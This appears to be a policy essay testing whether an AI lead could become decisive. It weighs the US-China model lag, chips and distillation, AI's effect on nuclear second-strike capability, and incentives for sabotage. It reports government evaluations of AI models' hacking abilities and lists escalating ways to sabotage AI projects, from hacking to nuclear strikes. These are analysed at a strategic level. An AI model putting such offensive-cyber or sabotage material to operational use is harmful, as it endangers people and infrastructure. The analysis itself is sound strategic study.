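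A lag of four to seven months fits Haigh's forecast that freely available models will match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. But AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, partly on real flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that it was the best open model so far but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

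### What the measurements miss

Two problems make the real American lead larger than the measured one. First, Epoch can only date a model from its public release, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though the figure is the writer's personal estimate. Second, open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their makers tune them more to the public tests.

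The measured lag also depends on which model a trailing model is compared with, because releases come in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing a trailing model with the next closed model above it gives a different lag from comparing it with the next one below, and prefers to fit smooth curves to both sides' releases.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded, by contrast, that the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. That is a difference in scores, which can be small on a test where all good models do well, even if the trailing company needs half a year to catch up. Aschenbrenner's claim depends on the lead in time.

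Models that trail in quality can be cheaper to run. A full attempt at one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the companies' advertised prices. A country that is behind in quality can therefore run more copies for the same money. Older abilities can still do damage. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

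### China's chips and power since 2024

When Aschenbrenner wrote, a Chinese model had only just passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. He rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American companies. But he thought China could catch up by building more power stations and chips than the United States and stealing the algorithms, or even a finished AI system.

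He expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest computing centres, and noted that China had built about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He also thought China's less advanced chips would be good enough, since Huawei's best AI chip seemed only two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's.

So far China has been short of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Huawei has since developed its own system for linking chips into large clusters, where chips that exchange data slowly sit idle much of the time. Epoch AI found that Huawei's system carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's, although the gap is shrinking. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that many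 accounts of a Chinese advantage in AI mistake resources for useful capabilities. China's electricity seems to be an example.

Chinese companies made up for part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on this, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving its work to Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the chip rules and new protections against copying could together widen the lag to nine months, but none of the 2026 measurements in the table above shows a gap that large.

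The size of the American lead in computing power depends on what one counts. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, estimated that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. The think tank IFP compared the two countries' leading companies instead and found a ratio of about 16 to one, even after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk.

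A country's total computing power matters less than how much of it one project can use. AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If the Chinese government put all of the country's 14% into one project, that project would have about as much as Google. The government would have to take the chips from everyone else in China who uses them, and training one model on chips at many sites is difficult. Still, a government that believed Aschenbrenner might think this worth doing.

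### Copying the leader's models

IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing should by itself give American companies a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation (training one model on another's answers).

AI companies often use distillation legitimately, to make small, cheap versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026). But American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported Chinese companies doing so. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model while this was happening, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours.

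The alleged numbers have since grown. In June 2026 Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports, and by September it alleged an Alibaba campaign of 151 million. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

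A ChinaTalk writer prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind others. A company a few months behind can also buy training data more cheaply, adopt methods others have shown to work, and pick up ideas from published research and gossip. The writer concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could do none of this.

American companies have begun to resist the copying of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the step-by-step reasoning that their models produce before answering, which is especially useful for training other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects people to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning helps least with programming, because customers can still see the code the model writes and the tools it uses, and a competitor can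 run the code to check whether it is worth learning from.

Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic would profit from both measures, so its estimate deserves some suspicion, although the lower end is close to IFP's calculation. Even this optimistic estimate falls only in the lower half of Aschenbrenner's range.

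Aschenbrenner worried more about theft of the AI system itself, which would erase the lead almost immediately. The copying campaigns that Anthropic describes were far slower because the copier still has to train its own model, and that model ends up weaker. A thief would still be short of chips, though. With a sixteenth of the owner's computing power, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of a stolen AI researcher, so the owner could start to pull ahead again.

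### How much AI speeds up AI research now

A six-month lead would matter more if AI progress were already accelerating. Epoch AI's index shows one acceleration, in April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90% faster. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method is a more likely cause than AI doing the research, because the AI of early 2024 could do little AI research.

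According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If AI had begun to speed up its own development greatly, the line should be bending upwards. Anthropic also looked for acceleration in its own work and reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up. Neither result rules out a smaller effect, and a speed-up that began inside a company this autumn might not appear in released models for months. The evidence therefore doesn't yet contradict Aschenbrenner's slower scenario, in which the speed-up at this stage is at most twofold.

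### Would the gap widen?

In Kokotajlo's analogy, two cars on a motorway stay the same time apart because they accelerate equally, but a rival that is short of chips might not accelerate as much as the leader. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, automates its research and then progresses three times as fast. By the time its rival can automate too, the leader has made 18 months of progress at the old rate. If the rival also speeds up threefold, it makes the same progress in six months. If a shortage of chips limits it to a twofold speedup, it needs nine months, so its lag grows from six months to nine.

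The leader might also stop releasing its best models, which would leave the rival much less to copy. By the estimates of IFP and ChinaTalk, this could roughly double the present lead even without any acceleration. The leader would lose income from customers, but it might accept that if its AI was designing better AI.

The gap may not widen this much, because each step in ability takes several times more computing than the last. IFP's 16-fold advantage amounts to four doublings and yields a 13-month lead. If each doubling is worth about the same, a rival with half the leader's chips would be only a little over three months behind. But that rule comes from a period when people did the research, and extra chips may be worth more when AI running on them does the research too.

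AI progress accelerated in 2024, but China didn't fall further behind. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored higher on Epoch's index than o1-mini, OpenAI's first small reasoning model, released four months earlier. Chinese companies could use o1-mini and had heard what kind of training it involved. They would know much less about an unpublished discovery made by an AI inside an American company.

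The country that is six months ahead today may not be the first to automate research. Automation depends more on particular skills than on average test scores, and ChinaTalk thinks the gap between China and the United States is smallest in writing software with little human help, which is most of what AI research involves. But the Chinese model GLM-5.2 stalled a third of the way through AISI's simulated cyberattack, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going. If it couldn't keep a long task going, Chinese models are further from automating research than their test scores suggest, because a research project takes far longer than such an attack.

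## Whether a leader could disarm a nuclear rival

China is about six months behind the United States in AI, but it has about 600 nuclear warheads. Even if the American lead grew to two years and produced far better drones and hackers, China could still answer an invasion by destroying American cities. Aschenbrenner's solution is for the leader to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Even some people who expect nearly as much from superintelligence as he does think this would be hard. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) argues that a state controlling a superintelligence might gain complete power over the world, but that it would probably have to undermine nuclear deterrence first, which the paper calls "a high bar".

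Deterrence depends on the second strike, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage, attacking it is suicidal, however large the attacker's arsenal. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, applied this idea to AI in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The end of mutual assured destruction?*, and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy follows the Cold War theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who held that once both sides can retaliate, the side that cares more and will run the greater risk usually wins a dispute. A richer and better-armed state can still put pressure on a nuclear power, but it cannot safely threaten that power's territory or the survival of its government.

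An attacker could defeat a rival's second strike in three ways: destroy all the rival's weapons in a disarming first strike, cut the networks that carry the order to launch, or intercept the missiles after launch. Most nuclear states guard against this by keeping several kinds of weapon. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also have missiles on trucks. Britain, however, relies on submarines alone.

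Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that deterrence will probably survive AI. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead could break it, mainly by making the necessary hardware cheap.

### Submarines

Aschenbrenner expects AI to be able to find submarines. It could do so by combining sonar recordings with readings from magnetic detectors, which respond to a submarine's steel hull, and from radar satellites, which might detect faint traces of its wake on the surface.

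Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so submarine hunters rely mainly on sound. Only low-pitched sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Submarines have also become so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* why better algorithms can't fully solve the problem of detecting submarines. Searching a large area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, an algorithm that wrongly says yes once in 10,000 times will report 100 submarines an hour that aren't there. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but misses more real submarines. Longer rows of microphones and longer listening times help, but sound loses its pattern as it crosses the ocean, which limits how much either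 can add.

The submarine also moves while the searcher is looking for it, sometimes into water the searcher has already covered. For a target that moves at random, the standard formula is

chance of having found it = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where *t* is the time spent searching and *T* is the time that one complete sweep of the area would take. The chance is 63% after one sweep's worth of searching and 95% after three, and it never reaches 100%. If the rival has six submarines at sea, the chance of having found all six after three sweeps is only 74%. Getting that to 99% takes more than six sweeps. This assumes a sensor that never makes mistakes and a crew that doesn't know anyone is looking for them. After finding each submarine, the searcher would also have to keep following it until the attack.

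Russia and China make the search harder by keeping their missile submarines close to home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. Clark and Walton of the Hudson Institute report that both countries have installed sensor networks in these waters, which could stop American submarines from following Russian ones. The American attack submarine force in the Atlantic and Pacific also shrank from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick argues that new undersea technology will first help the side protecting submarines, because sensors are much easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast. He expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second strike for the next 20 years and beyond.

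Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* after examining quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced sonar. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, improved detection, and it did so gradually.

Pimpale disagrees about satellites. He proposes a large group of radar satellites to spot wakes, laser satellites that could see submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. Stefanick accepts that radar can sometimes detect a submarine's wake, but he knows of no evidence that it works reliably in the open ocean against submarines moving slowly at great depth, as missile submarines normally do. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* says drones might eventually stalk submarines in swarms, but calls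 sending data through deep water in real time "a distant aspiration". A drone that has to surface to report may lose its target.

The United States has come closer to being able to disarm a nuclear rival than most people realise. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. The US Navy became very good at tracking them. Winter-Levy, citing a paper by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, says that the Soviets were slow to respond, but that the Americans never got close enough to attempt a disarming first strike. Pimpale goes further in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, saying that the United States could track almost all the Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. He adds that a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions,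 new missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

The Soviets eventually built quieter submarines and kept them in protected waters. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s, probably helped alert them that their submarines could be tracked. The case shows that a leader can hold a large advantage in submarine tracking for years, but that a rival can close the gap with quieter submarines and safer patrol areas, without matching the leader's sensors.

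Aschenbrenner could object that Stefanick and Sanchez assume something like today's pace of research. If undersea research ran ten times faster, 20 years of progress would take two. But the leader would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea, some in waters that Russia or China patrols. Faster research also wouldn't make quiet submarines louder, and a rival with good AI could use it to confuse the search. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests using underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. The rival could also just play recordings of one through underwater loudspeakers.

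### Launchers, silos and tiny drones

AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train an algorithm on. AI could also greatly reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs by narrowing down where each launcher might be.

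The searcher still has to find every launcher at about the same time, deep in hostile territory, and hit each one before it moves. The area that might contain a launcher grows quickly after the last sighting:

area = π × (speed × time)²

A truck that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within an area of about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes. At 80 kilometres an hour, the area is about 560 square kilometres. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so the true area is smaller, but this fourfold increase explains why Winter-Levy counts driving faster as a serious countermeasure.

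Lalwani describes other countermeasures from a paper by Thomas MacDonald of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A state could hang nets over its roads, build decoy trucks, or attack the satellites overhead in a crisis. Nets and decoys need no advanced AI, so a rival that is behind could still use them. Pimpale replies that radar satellites work through darkness and cloud, and that Russia and China keep their launchers parked in known garrisons in peacetime. He therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible. A worried government could keep more of its launchers on the road, though this would cost money and cause more accidents.

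Silos don't move, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and a government can launch silo missiles faster than any others. It may launch them as soon as its radars and satellites detect an attack, and destroying the silos after that would not stop the missiles.

The closest thing to a test of Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized sabotage drones came in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them near several air bases. American officials estimated that they hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten, including nuclear-capable bombers. The operation took about 18 months to prepare, and the aircraft were in the open. Small drones would do far less against a missile under a door weighing about a hundred tonnes, and they couldn't reach a submarine at sea. Today's smallest military drones fly for only about half an hour, so mouse-sized ones would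 need much better batteries. They would be more useful for surveillance than for sabotage, since *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that drones could watch mobile launchers constantly.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) reply to Aschenbrenner that nuclear weapons might resist AI because they are primitive. The first ones contained no computers, and nobody can hack a warhead that isn't connected to a network. Goldstein and Salib don't claim to know that Aschenbrenner is wrong. They think people who write about AI often underestimate it, and almost as often assume it can do anything.

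### Command networks

A leader that could stop its rival's launch orders might not need to find every weapon. Aschenbrenner mentions hacking, along with drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear command network, but also the hardest to assess.

These networks have many backups. The American one has more than 150 systems by Lalwani's count and more than 250 by the Modern War Institute's. The systems include satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers, and some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Hackers would also probably have to enter the network well before the attack and stay there unnoticed. If the rival discovered them, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

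Winter-Levy thinks that hacking could at least delay retaliation, which would give the attacker more time to find launchers and submarines. A delay is more plausible than shutting the network down for good. But a delay of a few hours helps only an attacker that is already close to finding all of them.

Some states have also prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to pass launch authority to lower commanders if an attack cut off the leadership, and Russia reportedly still has it. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Goldstein and Salib expect more states to make such arrangements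 if they fear AI. The United States, for example, could allow more people to order a launch.

All of this makes an attack on a command network less useful but also makes accidental war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A fully automatic system would have no officer to make that judgment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with the least confidence in their second strike are the most likely to automate in dangerous ways. A leader that frightened its rival without being able to disarm it could therefore end up less safe.

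### Missile defence and the Iranian example

To support his claim about missile defence, Aschenbrenner says Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of the 300 missiles in Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel. By Israel's count, about 170 of the roughly 320 weapons were drones, which are slow and easy to shoot down. About 120 were ballistic missiles, and American officials said about half of those failed on their own. Israel also had days of warning and help from several countries.

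Iran's later attacks relied on ballistic missiles and were more successful. In October 2024 it fired about 200, and satellite images showed more than 30 impacts on a single air base. In the war of June 2025 it fired more than 500, and Israel claimed to have intercepted 86% of those it tried to stop. That rate is good against conventional missiles, but against 300 nuclear warheads it would let 42 through, compared with 3 at 99%.

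Intercontinental missiles are harder to stop than Iran's. They fly at about 20 times the speed of sound, leaving the defender less than half an hour to respond. In space they can release decoys, which cost much less than interceptors and are hard to tell apart from warheads. Pimpale writes that the United States has 44 interceptors for such missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. If the misses are independent, firing four at each warhead would stop about 96% of warheads, but 44 interceptors are enough to do this for only 11 warheads.

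Soon after launch, a missile is still slow and bright and has not yet released its decoys, so it is easier to shoot down. But doing so requires interceptors in orbit, and most of them will be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18, a solid-fuelled missile, and many more to stop a faster-burning one. Winter-Levy estimates that a defence that might block North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

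AI could help predict missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. Winter-Levy, citing a paper by the physicist Laura Grego, still expects attackers to keep the advantage. An algorithm needs reliable data on a rival's decoys, and the rival can hide that data or stage misleading missile tests. The rival can also fire from unexpected directions or attack the defences themselves. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb in a lorry or a nuclear torpedo like Russia's Poseidon.

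### The cost argument

Pimpale argues that tracking submarines and intercepting missiles are physically possible, and that their high price has protected deterrence so far. He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends $10 for every $1 the attacker spends, and the attacker can always afford to build more. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only 10 cents for every $1 the attacker spends.

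Pimpale predicts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, but his example cuts the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000, a factor of 100. A tenfold cut would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The example also assumes one interceptor per missile. At today's 55% success rate, a defender facing 100 warheads would need about nine interceptors per warhead for a better than 90% chance of stopping them all. At a 90% success rate, three per warhead would be enough. The next table keeps the missile at $1 million and assumes that price includes extra warheads and decoys.

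| Interceptor price | Interceptors per missile | Defender's cost per $1 of missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $10 |
| $1 million | 1 | $1 |
| $100,000 | 1 | $0.10 |
| $100,000 | 9 (one warhead, 55% success rate) | $0.90 |
| $100,000 | 39 (three warheads and ten convincing decoys, 90% success rate) | $3.90 |

The last row shows that cheap interceptors are not enough if the defender cannot recognise decoys. Interceptors in orbit would largely avoid this problem, and Pimpale wants about 100,000 of them. Stopping one Hwasong-18 would take 1,600, so they could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough for his intended use, which is to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, but it would not stop an undamaged Chinese or Russian force.

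It is unclear whether AI could cut costs even tenfold. Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research, 21% or 22% on administration, and 31% to 51% on production. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale argues that components are overpriced too. A star tracker, which satellites use to find their orientation, can cost over $100,000 though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But most of that gap comes from spreading design and testing over very few units. A country building 100,000 interceptors would get much of the saving from mass production, with or without AI.

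A smaller saving could still matter. At a tenth of the price, the $3.5 trillion defence would cost $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford. The assumption that the rival's costs stay the same is harder to defend. A Chinese AI a year behind the American one would eventually make Chinese missiles cheaper too, so the cost ratio would favour the leader for about as long as its lead lasted.

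Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038, later than Aschenbrenner, who expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. Pimpale doesn't assume superintelligence or better robots. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build the means to disarm a rival, once its AI lead was large enough. On that estimate, a one-year lead would be too short, and a three-year lead would be enough only if the work went well.

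### Attacking without a test

A leader would also have to believe that its plan would work. Winter-Levy describes a disarming first strike as launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons in the belief that every part of the attack will succeed the first time. Lalwani imagines officials telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and doubts that the president would risk the country on that claim.

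The table below gives the average number of warheads that would get through at different success rates. The arsenal sizes are approximate, and the Russian figure counts only deployed long-range warheads.

| Rival | Warheads | Strike destroys 90% | Strike destroys 99% | Strike destroys 99% and defence stops 90% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,700 | 170 | 17 | 1.7 |
| China | 600 | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
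| North Korea | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

An average of 0.6 warheads landing still means about a 45% chance that at least one lands, if each one succeeds or fails independently. In practice, the outcomes wouldn't be independent. One undetected submarine could launch a dozen missiles, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. One wrong assumption about decoys could make all the interceptors miss.

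The leader could test parts of the plan by following submarines for a year, checking their positions against other intelligence, and firing interceptors at its own missiles. If the AI was right every time, the president's confidence would reasonably grow. But these tests can't reveal a submarine or decoy that nobody on the leader's side has noticed, and the leader can't rehearse finding and hitting everything at once. Lalwani cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that AI might improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. Winter-Levy says Geist also thinks some of these search problems may be too hard for any computer, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far himself.

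The leader might not have to attack if it could show its rival that resistance was hopeless. Pimpale notes, however, that a rival that sees the new systems can work on ways around them. Keeping them secret avoids this, but then the leader can gain from them only by attacking, and a spy could ruin the plan. Winter-Levy points out that some advances are easier to hide than others. A rival might never learn that AI had become much better at reading the leader's existing sonar recordings, but would probably notice a vast network of new sensors in the sea or interceptors in orbit.

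### How much damage is too much

All of this assumes that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Most academic specialists think so, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's warheads would devastate the United States. However, the American government has long planned to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible even if some would survive, an approach called damage limitation. Its supporters say that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a president who expects to lose two can make more believable threats.

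Both sides can cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Defence secretary Robert McNamara later said the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union 300. The Soviets withdrew their missiles from Cuba, as advocates of damage limitation would expect. But President Kennedy did not attack, and in return for the withdrawal he promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

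If AI let a leader cut the number of warheads it expected in retaliation from 300 to five, its threats would become more believable, which could win it concessions without a war. But the leader could not count on the light casualties that Aschenbrenner predicts, because five warheads on five large cities could kill millions of people.

Leaders differ in how much retaliation they would accept. Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments and countries already at war might risk losing a city or two. He also argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. Fewer deaths would make an attack easier to order but would not reduce the danger of retaliation. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

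### Russia, China and smaller nuclear states

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a different reason to doubt that deterrence will last. It argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time. A state with its own AI can use that time to build better submarines, decoys and missiles, which give it more time, while a state without AI falls further behind until its weapons no longer protect it.

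On this view the United States probably could not disarm China. China has fewer warheads than Russia and a less developed mix of weapons, but it would have its own AI to improve them. If the United States were two years ahead and needed two to five years to build its new systems, China would reach the same level of AI by the time they were finished. China would then only have to keep the United States unsure that an attack would work, which it could do without matching the American systems.

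Russia has far more warheads, and 11 missile submarines in 2023, but almost no AI industry. Pimpale expects it to depend on open-weight models several years behind the leaders. That estimate looks too high, since the best open-weight models are now less than a year behind, although Russia would struggle to get enough chips to run many copies. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects Russia's economy to become so small by comparison that the country might collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. But Russia kept its nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse, and nobody could force it to give them up. A famine in the 1990s did not stop North Korea from testing its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

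Smaller arsenals are easier to disarm. North Korea has perhaps 50 warheads, and most of its missiles travel on trucks, so a leader with good satellites and interceptors might succeed there first. Britain and France each normally keep at least one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have fewer targets but would still need to find submarines at sea. Pimpale also notes that NATO members promise to defend one another, so a country that attacked one nuclear member might have to disarm all three.

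Disarming a rival would be harder if China were the leader. Its 600 warheads are too few to blindly bombard the tens of millions of square kilometres of open sea where American submarines can hide. China would have to build many more weapons before it could use better sensors for a first strike.

A leader could also gain a great deal without disarming anyone. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States did not care enough about Ukraine to risk nuclear war. They argue that a country with AGI could win many wars of this kind while staying out of its nuclear rivals' own territory. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend itself but might be unable to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. The leading country would have to judge how far it could push before a rival used nuclear weapons,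 and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* warns that a government's decision to use them can depend on domestic politics or a national leader's sense of honour, which are hard to predict.

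## What a trailing state could do before the lead pays off

By Pimpale's estimate, a trailing nuclear power would have two to five years to act before the leader could find its submarines and stop its missiles. It could build more warheads, steal the leader's AI, or attack the computing centres that the AI runs on. Aschenbrenner fears such an attack, and writes in *Situational Awareness* that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

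He proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win, with a lead of perhaps two years. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on new weapons. He thinks they would agree because they would know they had lost, and he wants the offer to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western project. He models the deal on the agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, under which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology.

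He doubts that a treaty could hold any earlier. The arms control of the 1980s left the Americans and Soviets with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a lead of a few months in superintelligence is decisive, a country that cheats could come to dominate its rivals.

China would have the strongest reason to attack just when an American victory became clear, and the deal would then offer it only an American promise that nobody could enforce. Oscar Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, but gives his own views in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before winning that would bind it afterwards. He suggests that it might build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same rule, but he doubts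 that it would accept such a tight constraint. For a similar reason, the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

If the lead were less decisive than Aschenbrenner believes, China could hold the United States to its word, because it could still destroy American cities. But China would then have less reason to accept the deal.

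### When sabotage pays

The more decisive a state thinks its rival's lead will be, the more it will risk to stop it. A simple model with made-up scores shows where the choice changes. The leader first decides whether to race to superintelligence, and the follower sees that decision before choosing whether to sabotage the project. Scores run from 0 (losing everything) to 100 (complete dominance).

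| What happens | Leader's score | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back, follower does nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Leader races, follower does nothing, and the lead is not decisive | 70 | 50 |
| Leader races, follower does nothing, and the lead is decisive | 100 | 0 |
| Leader races, follower sabotages the project | 30 | 30 |

If the trailing state thinks the lead will be decisive with probability *p*, doing nothing has an expected value of 50 × (1 − *p*). Sabotage is worth 30, so it is the better choice when *p* is above 40%.

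| Follower's belief that the lead is decisive | Value to it of doing nothing | Its best reply to a race | Leader's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | Do nothing | Race |
| 30% | 35 | Do nothing | Race |
| 50% | 25 | Sabotage | Hold back |
| 90% | 5 | Sabotage | Hold back |

The leader holds back from racing only if it knows what the follower believes. If it thinks China sees a 20% chance that the lead would be decisive, when China really sees a 60% chance, it will race and provoke an attack. The follower acts on its own estimate, so a mistaken belief that the lead would be decisive can start a war as easily as a correct one.

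The threshold also depends on how dangerous the sabotage is. If sabotage would probably lead to nuclear war, so the follower scores it at 10 instead of 30, the follower should attack only when *p* is above 80%.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) turns this logic into a policy. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect great powers to threaten to sabotage any rival project that might lead to superintelligence, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state stops the project before it succeeds.

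Delaney lists what China might do to an American project, from mildest to most extreme:

1. Hack training runs and data centres.
2. Cut cables or damage power connections without admitting it.
3. Assassinate leading researchers.
4. Hit data centres with conventional missiles.
5. Hit them with small nuclear weapons.
6. Explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across the country.

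He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. AI projects are exposed to several of them today. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, note that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. They add that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. China could do this without striking American soil, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner compares the situation to a Cold War in which most of the world's uranium was in Berlin.

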